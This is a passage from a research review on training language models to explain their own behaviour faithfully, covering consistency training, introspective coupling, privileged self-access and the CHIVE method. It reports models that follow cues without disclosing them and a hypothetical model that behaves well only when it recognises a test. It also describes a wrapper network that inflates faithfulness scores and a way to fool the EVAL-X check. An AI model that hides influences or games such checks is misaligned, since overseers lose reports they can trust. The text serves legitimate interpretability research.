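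They trained GPT-3.5 on one kind of cue, a user suggesting an answer, phrased in 64 ways. The suggestions pointed to random options, so the model could not benefit from following or opposing them. For most kinds of cue, the table shows how much more often than chance the cue led the model to a particular wrong answer. For the last two kinds before the average, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model had the same amount of further training on its own responses, but without cues.

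| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black squares beside the correct answers in the examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
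| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The effect therefore extended to most of the new cues, though not evenly. Chua and colleagues suggest that an argument is harder to resist because the model copies the argument's flawed steps, and that the order of two responses gives the model no text to learn to ignore. Varied wording in training helped, since the average reduction on new cues was 37%, compared with 20% when training used only one version of the suggestion.

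The training also reduced the problem in the flat example, in which the reasoning supports the answer but a cue has shaped both. Chua and colleagues read 971 responses to general knowledge questions and found that this coherent but biased reasoning fell from 27.2% of responses to 15.1%. This reasoning is hard for a person to catch because it contains no contradiction.

Consistency training did not make GPT-3.5 disclose the cues that still influenced its answers. When the model followed a user's suggestion, it said so in 4% of the responses researchers checked before training and in none afterwards. It never mentioned most of the other cues. The training also made the model worse at tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes, with accuracy falling from 52.4% to 45.0%, so it had partly learned to disregard information it needed.

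Later reinforcement learning with a flawed reward can undo the benefit. This happened to the debiased model that Turpin, Arditi and colleagues compared with a model trained by verbalization fine-tuning.

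## Whether explanations describe the adjusted network or its earlier version

Labels found by experiment describe a model as it was before training. But training on these labels also changes the parameters that produce the model's answers, so a model could learn every label perfectly and still describe its earlier version. *Behavioural drift* is the change in a model's ordinary answers caused by training it on explanations.

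For example, training might make the model in the temple-mound case less deferential, so that it chooses Mississippian with or without the professor's opinion. It would then be false that removing the opinion would change the model's answer, but that would still be the label. Training would therefore penalise the model for the true explanation that its answer would stay the same.

Drift can be large. When Doi and colleagues trained a model on one-word explanations, its accuracy on news headlines fell by more than 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by training a second model to explain an unchanged one, and Hase and Potts had the model answer the questions again in every round. Both solutions take extra work, so it would help if explanations stayed accurate as the model changed, without new labels.

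### Introspective coupling

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that they sometimes do. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on three tasks, each with a cue that could affect the response:

- *Hinted questions* are general knowledge questions with a line such as "Hint: A".
- *Moral judgments* are about stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The cue is an instruction that presents the story as someone else's post.
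- *Refusals* involve harmless and harmful requests. The cue describes the user, for example as a teacher preparing health material for adults.

The model learned to state whether removing the cue would change its response, and what the response would then be. Training reduced this loss:

loss = −average of log *P*(label | question) + λ × average divergence between the original and current answer probabilities

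The second term penalizes drift, measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model gave one of two answers a probability of 80% and the current model gives it 60%, the penalty is 0.09. If the current model gives it only 20%, the penalty is 0.83. Guo and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight (λ = 1).

The penalty reduced drift but did not eliminate it. On about a fifth of the hinted questions, the trained model's answer with or without the hint differed from the original model's. Some of these differences made the label wrong for the trained model. When that happened, the trained model's explanation matched its own behaviour rather than the original model's 79% of the time for hinted questions, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Across all the hinted questions, its explanations were right about its own behaviour 88% of the time and about the original model's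 78.5% of the time, although every label described the original model. Guo and colleagues call this tendency to match current behaviour *introspective coupling*.

The result for refusals may be weaker because the task is harder, since whether a reply counts as a refusal depends on the whole reply rather than a single letter. Removing the cue also almost never turned a helpful reply into a refusal, so the labels included few examples of that explanation and the model never learned to give it.

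The trained model's new behaviour might have been easier to describe. To check this, the researchers trained another copy of the original Qwen3-8B on labels for the new behaviour. This copy explained that behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the trained model, which never saw those labels.

Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the model's original behaviour better than its current behaviour. The model also drifted much further. By the end of training, it gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, in about 54% of cases, compared with 86% with the penalty. Even a very small penalty (λ = 0.005) produced coupling.

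### Evidence from inside the model

If the model uses the same internal computation to answer and to explain, changing that computation should affect both. Guo and colleagues tested this on pairs of prompts that had the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to only one of them. They copied activations from one prompt to the other, one layer and word at a time, and measured how far the answer and the explanation moved towards those of the source prompt. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the drift penalty, 0.527 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model.

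These results concern the network's answer with the hint. The explanation also has to state what the network would answer without it, and the evidence for that part is less clear. The two effects were correlated when the researchers patched from a prompt where the hint mattered into one where it did not, but not in the other direction. Guo and colleagues cannot explain this difference.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found similar evidence in a model with no training on explanations. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly generated preferences, such as how much they cared about a washing machine's noise and price. The training data included the correct choices but never described the preferences.

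Early in training, the preferences implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the true preferences, but the preferences it described correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had therefore learned to make good choices long before it could accurately describe how it was choosing.

The researchers then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their choices. They scored how much each component contributed to choosing and to describing. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, the components that mattered most for both tasks were in layer 38. In the inaccurate models, the components that mattered most for describing were also in layer 38, but those for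 choosing were in layer 49. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing language machinery to use. Smaller Qwen models learned to make the choices but not to describe them.

### When coupling appears

Guo and colleagues proposed that coupling depends on how often the labels are true of the model as it changes during training. They tested this by rewriting the labels at every step so that a chosen share were true of the current model. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were true. At 60% or less, the explanations became poor descriptions of both the current and the original behaviour. The model's answers drifted about equally far from the original in all these runs, so the difference in coupling came from the share of true labels rather than from closeness to the original model.

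The 70% threshold probably doesn't apply to other settings. False labels did little harm at the usual *learning rate*, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, so the researchers used a rate five times higher in this experiment. In another experiment at the usual rate, they trained Qwen3-8B on labels that described Llama-3.1-8B. These labels agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of examples, but Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's. Their accuracy about Qwen's own behaviour did fall, from 88% to 69%.

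The results at different learning rates are also evidence against the hypothesis. Higher rates made the model drift further from the behaviour in the labels, which should have weakened coupling. Instead, the gap between accuracy about current behaviour and accuracy about original behaviour grew from zero at the lowest rate. Both kinds of accuracy fell as the rate rose, so a large gap can mean that the model describes its current behaviour badly and its original behaviour even worse.

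Coupling also depended on the number of trainable parameters. Guo and colleagues usually updated every parameter, but they also tried *low-rank adapters*, small sets of added parameters whose size depends on a number called the rank. Coupling appeared only at rank 96 and above, although the models drifted at every rank. They conclude that several factors are involved and that their account is incomplete. A developer therefore can't assume that explanations describe the adjusted model, and needs to repeat some of the experiments after training.

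### Further training that changes behaviour

Each round of training can change the behaviour that a model's explanations are supposed to describe. Guo and colleagues tested an extreme case by mixing explanation training with invented science questions, such as which made-up label applies to a "sorvian crystal". The model learned arbitrary answers to these questions, but its explanation training covered only ordinary questions. It still explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5% of the invented questions and 79.8% of new ones. A model with the same explanation training but no invented questions did no better than chance at explaining this behaviour.

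The result for new questions is less impressive than it looks, because the model nearly always followed the hint on them. If it had always replied that its answer would change, it would have been right about 75% of the time. But it also had to state the answer it would give without the hint, which it could not do by giving the same reply every time.

The researchers also tried four more realistic mixtures. They combined the hinted questions with either ordinary chat conversations or warm, empathetic replies, which tend to make models more sycophantic. They combined the refusal task with either general web text or examples of blunt refusals. In every case, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour better than its original behaviour. The models mostly kept their general abilities in the two mixtures the researchers checked, though combining the refusal task with web text lowered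 scores by about 5 points on maths problems and 7 points on a test of truthfulness.

An earlier experiment gave a similar but weaker result. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained GPT-4o to predict features of its own replies, then changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% of the time versus 21.7%), but most were still wrong.

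Developers can also try to prevent drift. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change its behaviour. In one version, a drift penalty on 1% of the training examples kept the model's ordinary answers almost unchanged. Its predictions did not become more accurate, so outdated labels were probably not what limited them. The penalty is still useful because a company could add explanation training at the end with little change to the behaviour it had already tuned and tested.

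### The privileged-access test

Like the models Cheah and colleagues trained to give yes-or-no replies, a model could predict its own behaviour well just by learning regularities, such as that it usually follows hints on difficult law questions. Any capable model could learn these from the same examples. Alternatively, the model might have *privileged access*, meaning it can use information about itself that an outside model doesn't have.

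Binder and colleagues devised a test to tell these apart. They train one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples. Both then predict what the first model will do in new cases. If the first model does better, it must be using something that the examples don't contain. Repeating the test with the models' roles swapped guards against the possibility that one is simply more capable.

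In most of their tasks, Binder and colleagues had a model predict a simple feature of its short reply to a prompt, such as the second character or whether the model would choose an even number. The table compares their results with those of later researchers. Each row covers predictions of one model's behaviour.

| Researchers | What the models predicted | Model being predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
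|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Features of short replies | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Features of short replies | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Binder and colleagues | Influence of hints and follow-up questions | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |
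| Karvonen and colleagues | Effect of many kinds of edit | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, separately | About equal | About equal |

Too little training for the other model is unlikely to explain the advantage on short replies, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% even with more training examples. But the advantage disappeared when the task was to predict the influence of hints, which matters more for explanations.

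Research on other kinds of self-knowledge is just as divided. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used reinforcement learning to make three families of models better at answering many kinds of question about their own behaviour, but found no consistent sign that the gains came from privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which models judge their own *temperature*, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models were no better at this than at judging the temperature of other models. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they tend to respond, even without special training. The review concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under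 favourable conditions, but that it is neither universal nor reliable.

### Why the results on hints conflict

Li and colleagues found an advantage and Karvonen and colleagues did not, but both used the same pair of models, so a difference between models can't explain the results. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure of the reason, but suggest that the advantage may be fragile or may take more data to appear in a broad task. A model might first have to learn the general patterns in its behaviour, which takes longer when the examples involve thousands of different edits than when every example involves a hint. Each of their models trained on 23,944 examples, which may not have been enough.

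The information given to the models may matter more. Li and colleagues gave the explainer the question and the hint but not the response, and asked it to state what the answer would be without the hint. Qwen could do this by answering the question itself, whereas Llama had to predict which option Qwen would choose. Karvonen and colleagues instead gave both models Qwen's full response and asked a yes-or-no question about it. The response gave Llama much of the information that only Qwen would otherwise have had.

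The need to state an answer doesn't explain the whole advantage. When Li and colleagues scored only whether the answer would change, Qwen still led by 87.0 to 70.5 on a 100-point scale. But access to its own answer helps a model with that question too, because a hint in favour of B can't change the answer if the model would choose B anyway.

This account fits the other results less well. Binder and colleagues found no advantage for hints, though they tested different models and included follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?". A model that can predict its first answer may still be unable to predict whether it would change that answer when challenged.

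The studies also differ in the size of the update to the model. Karvonen and colleagues used low-rank adapters of rank 64, and Guo and colleagues found no coupling below rank 96. However, coupling and privileged access are different measurements, and Binder and colleagues found a clear advantage on short replies after training Llama with low-rank adapters. Researchers could test which difference matters by repeating the hint experiment with the response visible and hidden, and with adapters of several sizes.

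### Simulation and self-knowledge

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models predicted their own behavior by *self-simulation*. To predict the second character of its reply, a model might first compute the reply internally and then pick out that character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the protagonist's name in a story they would write, since a model can't compute a whole story internally before it writes the first word.

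Self-simulation would also explain much of introspective coupling. If Qwen recomputes its answer to the question each time it explains a hint, it uses its current parameters, so its explanation follows any drift. It could still do this after training on Llama's labels, because it can compute its own answers but not Llama's. Guo and colleagues have not shown that this happens, though their patching results are consistent with it.

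*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that this kind of privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model uses its internal states when it simulates its answer, but it does so in every task. To introspect, it would also have to represent facts about those states, for example that it had reached an answer by guessing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes the advantage in self-prediction to the concepts a model has learned, and does not take these results as proof that models are aware of their own processing.

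Singh and colleagues also show how easily a test can overstate a model's self-knowledge. They re-examined an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict labels that other researchers had derived from its internal activations. A simple classifier given only the words of the input, before the model had processed them, did at least as well. The model could therefore have succeeded by recognising features of the text rather than by reading its activations.

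### Accurate explanations without privileged access

People who use an explanation mainly need it to be true. If a model correctly reports that it would have chosen Mississippian without the professor's opinion, a reader learns not to trust the answer, whether the report comes from self-simulation or from learned regularities. A trained model can also give such a report immediately, without anyone running the question again.

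But if a model has no privileged access, an outside model could give the same report. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had no training on their behaviour and only read the transcript. A company could choose between self-explanation and an outside explainer based on cost and convenience. One advantage of an outside explainer is that training it can't change the answers of the model it describes.

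A lack of privileged access would matter most for influences that leave no trace in the prompt or the response. Suppose a model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested, but never mentions this. An outside model could only guess from how artificial the prompt looks. Without privileged access, the tested model's own explanation would be no better than that guess, even if it had scored well on thousands of questions containing hints. Unspoken awareness of testing is also hard to check by editing the prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, so researchers have few reliable labels for training or testing explanations of it.

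The negative results don't prove that models lack this information. The test compares average accuracy, so it could miss privileged access that helps in only a few cases, and it measures only what one kind of training elicited. Atkinson and colleagues found that preferences could guide a model's choices while the model described them incorrectly, and that the model could report those same preferences after more training. A model might likewise have information about an influence that it hasn't yet been trained to report.

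## Whether more accurate explanations carry over to new inputs and tasks

Researchers can only train a model to explain influences that they know how to test. For example, they can add a cue, such as a professor's opinion, to a thousand questions and check which answers change. But people most need explanations of influences that nobody thought to test, so the value of the training depends on how far its benefits extend. New questions with a familiar cue are closest to the training data, followed by new subjects, new cues, and finally ordinary behaviour with no added cue.

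### New questions and new datasets

Training can fail to make explanations more accurate even on new questions with the kinds of cues used in training, as it did when Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B-A22B on cues that argue against an option. These cues changed 18% of the model's answers, compared with 22% for cues that recommend an option, so they were strong enough to matter. The instructions for rewriting the reasoning also covered cases where a cue had led the model to reject an answer.

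Cues that recommend an option gave much better results. Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, on MMLU questions with cues, then tested it on three datasets not used in that training. The table shows G-mean.

| Dataset | Subject | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (used in training) | General knowledge | 51.0% | 79.1% | 28 |
| ARC | School science | 54.7% | 89.8% | 35 |
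| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgments | 35.8% | 63.6% | 28 |
| MedQA | Medical board exams | 24.7% | 71.8% | 47 |

The gains on the new datasets matched or exceeded the gain on MMLU, though MedQA also had the most room to improve. A professor's opinion looks much the same beside a medical question as beside an archaeology question, so a model that has learned to report it for one subject can probably report it for another. The training also did little harm to performance on other tasks. After gpt-oss-120b trained on ARC, its accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.1% on 1,000 questions from a different benchmark, which the researchers chose because written reasoning helps with them.

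Cheah and colleagues' results depended more on the kind of change. They trained models on two datasets, one about whether one sentence follows from another and one about social situations, and tested them on two others, ComVE, which tests common sense, and StrategyQA. The table shows the results for Phi-CCT.

| | Familiar datasets, after training | New datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions, Qwen3-8B | 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |
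| Opinions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Inserted words, Qwen3-8B | 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Inserted words, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |

The highest score, 0.691, is for one model and one kind of change. Llama kept only about a third of its score when the dataset changed, and what either model learned about inserted words carried over little. Opinions probably carried over better than inserted words because they came from a short list of templates, such as "My teacher believes the answer is", which appeared at the end of the prompt in every dataset. The inserted words varied, and whether an adverb matters depends on the sentence around it. This doesn't explain why Qwen did so much better than Llama with opinions.

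Training the models to give yes-or-no replies about influence transferred worse than reinforcement learning on explanations. The correlation between these replies and the true influence never exceeded 0.14 on the new datasets. Cheah and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning transferred better because it works with ordinary language rather than a single word.

Doi and colleagues tested transfer between less similar tasks. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Tulu-2 to name the word that mattered most when it judged whether a social media post was positive or negative. This training raised the pass rate of its explanations by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news headlines, roughly half the gains from training directly on those tasks (12.2 and 9.6 points).

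The model's accurate explanations often named "hate" or "love" for posts, but "Iraq", "Google" or "Stocks" for headlines, so it had not just memorised a list of emotional words. However, the improvement carried over reliably only when the model had to name a word. Training models to blank out or replace the word did not make their explanations much more accurate on new tasks.

### Longer explanations and other styles

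Because a useful explanation often needs more than one word, Doi and colleagues let models trained on one-word explanations use any number of words. On posts, the training raised the larger model's pass rate from 23.4% to 43.5% when it named words. The gains were smaller when the models blanked out words. When the models rewrote the text, the larger one improved from 34.5% to 49.7% and the smaller one got slightly worse.

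Longer explanations have an advantage on this test, because removing five words is more likely to change the answer than removing one. The researchers corrected for this by comparing explanations of the same length, from one to five words. Only the models that named words improved consistently.

The benefits also extended to other styles of explanation. On posts, a model trained only to name the most important word became better at blanking out words and at rewriting the text so that its own answer would change. A model can do all three tasks by finding an influential word, so the training may have improved that one skill, even though the first task asks for words that support the answer and the last asks for a text that contradicts it. Some comparisons are weak because the researchers excluded explanations in the wrong format, which in a few cases left fewer than 50.

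### New cues

Hase and Potts kept six of their twelve cues out of training, so a model could not do well on them by memorising specific phrases. After training with rewritten reasoning, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 81% on those six cues. Reinforcement learning alone levelled off at around 67%, even though both methods used the same reward.

The difference may arise because the rewrites follow a fixed pattern in which any new cue can replace the old one. Disclosures that a model writes without this pattern may be more closely tied to particular cues.

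Larger models gained more from the training. Hase and Potts tested Qwen3 models ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. The smallest and largest both started with a G-mean of 35% on the reserved cues, and training raised the smallest to 61% and the largest to 70%. But the largest did not clearly outperform a 30-billion-parameter version, which disclosed more real influences and also reported more false ones. Three models from one family are not enough to establish a trend.

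Even the reserved cues are close to the training data. Each is text added to a question with two possible answers, and the model only has to report whether that text changed its choice.

### New kinds of influence

If a model has learned a general rule of mentioning whatever changed its answer, training it on opinions should also improve its explanations of inserted words. Cheah and colleagues tested this in both directions with both models. On the familiar datasets, only Llama improved, and only when it was trained on opinions and tested on inserted words. Its Phi-CCT rose from 0.048 to 0.178. If the two kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.178 corresponds to being right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other three scores changed by less than 0.02.

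Cheah and colleagues write that Llama's improvement transferred from words to opinions, but their table of results shows transfer from opinions to words. They treat the result as a sign that Llama learned an abstract rule. They argue that random words have no fixed template to memorise, so a model trained on them has to learn something more general. If the table is right, the model that improved was trained on opinions, which do follow templates, and this argument does not apply.

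Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and the generic questions that a language model wrote for them, so they trained a separate model for each. They conclude that training may need a wide variety of data to cover the situations that matter.

### Training on causes found in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues created more varied data with a method called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). An AI agent finds surprising behaviour in responses to real prompts, then edits the prompts to discover what caused it.

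In one case, the prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but it returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. It reappeared with other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", so the names evidently caused the mistake.

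CHIVE has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers tens of thousands of prompts, with 10 to 30 responses to each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. **Screen.** An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
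3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. It repeats this 5 to 15 times with different edits, to rule out other causes as well as to confirm the real one.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

The researchers made two kinds of training data from the results. In *counterfactual prediction*, the model sees its own response and a proposed edit, and predicts, "Yes" or "No", whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The right answer is "Yes" if the measured change was at least 50 points and "No" if it was at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between makes the labels less sensitive to chance. The "No" cases are not obvious, because the investigator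 thought each edit was worth trying.

In *open-ended explanation*, the model has to explain its own behavior, and training rewards it for reproducing the investigator's report. This would be more useful in practice than predicting the effect of an edit, which helps only if someone has already thought of the edit.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Opus ran 28,330 investigations of Qwen3-8B, which cost about $26,000. Because Qwen3-8B might simply have learned from a much stronger investigator, the researchers had Qwen3.5-397B-A17B investigate itself.

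#### Predicting the effect of an edit

The researchers tested both models on investigations kept out of training, some from WildChat and others from PETRI, a tool that puts models through simulated conversations designed to reveal harmful behaviour. Both models became much better at telling which edits would matter, and nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8.

They also tested the models on hints, which the training had not targeted. One test set had Reddit stories about personal conflicts with the user's opinion added, and the other had MMLU questions with five of the cues from Hase and Potts. The model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and in half the cases it did change.

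| Model and test | Influenced cases caught, before → after | False alarms, before → after | Opus 4.8: caught, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit stories | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% | 67%, 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% | 75%, 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Reddit stories | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 32%, 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, MMLU | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% | 62%, 3% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "Yes" almost every time, so it was right about half the time. Training raised its accuracy to roughly 87% on the Reddit stories, better than Opus, and 65% on MMLU, well below Opus. The larger model, by contrast, hardly ever answered "Yes", and after training it still missed most of the hints that had changed its answers.

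These figures understate how well the larger model learned to give a higher probability of "Yes" to cases where a hint had mattered. That probability was usually still too low for it to answer "Yes". A developer who could see the probabilities could set a lower threshold, but someone who only asked the model would usually get the wrong answer in these cases.

#### Whether the hints were really new

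Karvonen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier training of this kind had transferred to an entirely held-out setting. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a setting. The new datasets and cues in Hase and Potts's study don't count as entirely held-out settings, because the task was always to report a cue added to a question. Llama's transfer from opinions to inserted words involved a new kind of influence, but the transfer was small and the questions came from the same datasets.

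The work of Doi and colleagues is harder to rule out. A model trained on emotional posts explained its answers about news headlines better, so both the influences and the behaviour were new. Only the request to name the most important word stayed the same. The introspection adapters of Shenoy and colleagues also worked on behaviours unlike those in their training. But the adapters describe a model's general tendencies, whereas Karvonen and colleagues are concerned with the causes of a particular response.

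CHIVE's test also kept the request the same, using the template from training for its questions about hints. Removing a user's opinion is one of many edits that an investigator might try in a real conversation, and Karvonen and colleagues describe predicting the effect of a hint as a narrow version of their training task. The result is therefore best understood as transfer from a broad task to a narrow one that nobody had specifically trained for. Hase and Potts looked for transfer in the other direction, from cues to more general questions, and did not find it. This gives developers a reason to train on varied, naturally occurring behaviour rather than on more examples of planted cues.

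### Explaining ordinary behaviour

The open-ended explanations transferred less well, although they came from the same investigations. The researchers asked the models why they had given an answer and checked whether the explanation attributed the answer to the hint in the right cases. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus's 64%, but Qwen3-8B did not improve.

On other held-out investigations, the explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones. A strong simulator can already infer a lot from the transcript, so a confident but wrong explanation probably harms its predictions more.

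Open-ended explanation may have improved less than prediction because the investigator's written reports are less reliable labels than measured outcomes. Open-ended explanation is also harder, since nobody tells the model which feature might matter.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gives partial support for training on this kind of data. In a second training stage, the researchers used CHIVE's method to write questions about how edits would change the assistant's behaviour. They had the observer reason before stating a probability, and rewarded it when that probability was close to the measured rate. They also included multiple-choice questions about what the assistant would say.

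None of the five tests resembled the training data. When the observer reasoned before answering, it ranked a case with the problem above one without it 71.9% of the time before this stage and 82.3% afterwards. The later score only matched that of a larger outside model that read the transcripts, and it was lower than the observer's best score without reasoning, 90.7%. The researchers think the score with reasoning was lower mainly because a stated probability, such as 20%, is coarser than the probabilities the model computes internally.

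Without reasoning, the observer's biggest advantages over other methods were on the two tests of hidden influence. One measured whether a user's view had shifted the model's moral judgment, and the other whether irrelevant information about values had shifted a numerical estimate. These are the cases where a transcript is least likely to show what happened. However, the study is not a replication of CHIVE's result on hints, because it used one different model and mixed in other training data.

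The training also seemed to carry over from the observer to the assistant. The assistant's own score on the same kind of questions rose from 77.6% to 89.2% after the training. The assistant may have picked up the observer's skill, or the training may have made its behaviour easier to detect. An outside model's score rose only from 82.8% to 84.8% on the new transcripts, which is some evidence that easier detection was not the main reason.

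Ordinary behaviour is probably harder to explain than these results suggest. CHIVE's main tests include only behaviour with a clear cause that one edit can isolate. For Qwen3-8B on WildChat, the researchers kept 1,497 of 4,041 claims after balancing and filtering. They report the same conclusions without the filters, but even the full set leaves out rare behaviour and effects of moderate size. For example, it would seldom include an answer that depends a little on each of ten details in a conversation.

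Success with planted behaviour also doesn't reliably predict success with natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that translate a model's activations into readable descriptions. Other researchers had used each tool to uncover behaviours planted by fine-tuning, but none helped Opus 4.8 predict the effects of edits on natural behaviour. The descriptions often included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The introspection adapters may have a similar limitation, since Shenoy and colleagues tested them on models with behaviours learned from fine-tuning.

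It is also unclear whether training on CHIVE's data would make a chain of thought more faithful. Karvonen and colleagues turned off written reasoning in the models they trained, and they tested the observer on transcripts from an assistant that answered without it.

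## How a score can rise without a more accurate explanation

Most of the evidence that training makes explanations more accurate is a rise in scores. But training changes a network in whatever way raises the score, and some of those changes don't make the explanations more accurate.

### A wrapper that inflates comprehensiveness

Hsia and colleagues showed how far a score can rise while the explanations stay the same. They took a classifier of film reviews, with attributions that marked the top 10% of words in each review, and added a second network in front of it. This *case detector* learned to recognise three kinds of text, and the wrapped classifier responded differently to each:

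- For a normal review, it gave the original classifier's output.
- For the marked words alone, it set its confidence in the predicted label to 100%.
- For a review without the marked words, it set that confidence to 0%.

Users submit only normal reviews, so they would see the same predictions and explanations as before. But comprehensiveness depends on the classifier's confidence after the marked words are deleted, and the wrapper controls that confidence. In the earlier example, deleting "like" and "great" lowered confidence from 70% to 40%, for a score of 0.30. With the wrapper, confidence would fall to zero and the score would be 0.70, the highest possible for that review.

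| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored higher than any real explanation method did without it. Sufficiency changed much less, because the classifier was already about 86% confident when given only the marked words.

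The wrapper works because text with missing words is easy to recognise. On the film reviews, the case detector correctly identified the kind of text at least 85% of the time. A network trained to raise comprehensiveness could learn something similar without anyone intending it, since losing confidence whenever words are missing would raise its score.

DiET creates a milder form of this pressure, because a classifier could partly satisfy its training objective by learning what masked images look like. Bhalla and colleagues' tests with known masks are therefore important, because they compare the attributions with something other than the classifier's response to masking.

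Training on masked inputs, as Hase and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem. Because the network has been trained on inputs with missing words, a high score is less likely to come from erratic predictions on them. But a wrapper could still recognise masked text just as easily and treat it differently. Hsia and colleagues also object that nobody has given a positive argument that this training makes the scores meaningful.

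EVAL-X, a proposed check that has been tested on reviews, uses a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked reviews. An explanation passes if the evaluator can work out a review's label from the words the explanation marks. The check is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by marking a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

To fool the evaluator, Hsia and colleagues marked the ten words in each review that were most typical, in the training data, of the label the classifier had predicted. The evaluator got 83.7% of the labels right from these words, close enough to the classifier's accuracy of 92.5% to pass. But the choice of words depended only on the classifier's prediction, not on how the classifier had reached it.

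A score can also change when researchers alter the test but not the network. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) compared three attribution methods on handwritten digits by replacing pixels, starting with those each method ranked most important. When they replaced pixels with random noise, plain gradients did best, with a score of 20.2 (lower is better), and layer-wise relevance propagation did worst, with 25.2. When they blurred the pixels instead, layer-wise relevance propagation did best, with 19.3, and plain gradients scored 23.0. Both replacements are common, so a researcher could choose whichever favours their preferred method. Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking methods across many settings. The same precaution would help when comparing a network before and after adjustment.

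### Training on one measure and testing on the others

If training has only taught a model to satisfy one test, its scores on other tests should not improve. Sun and colleagues checked this for chains of thought with a framework called FaithMATE. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (school science) and LogiQA (logic).

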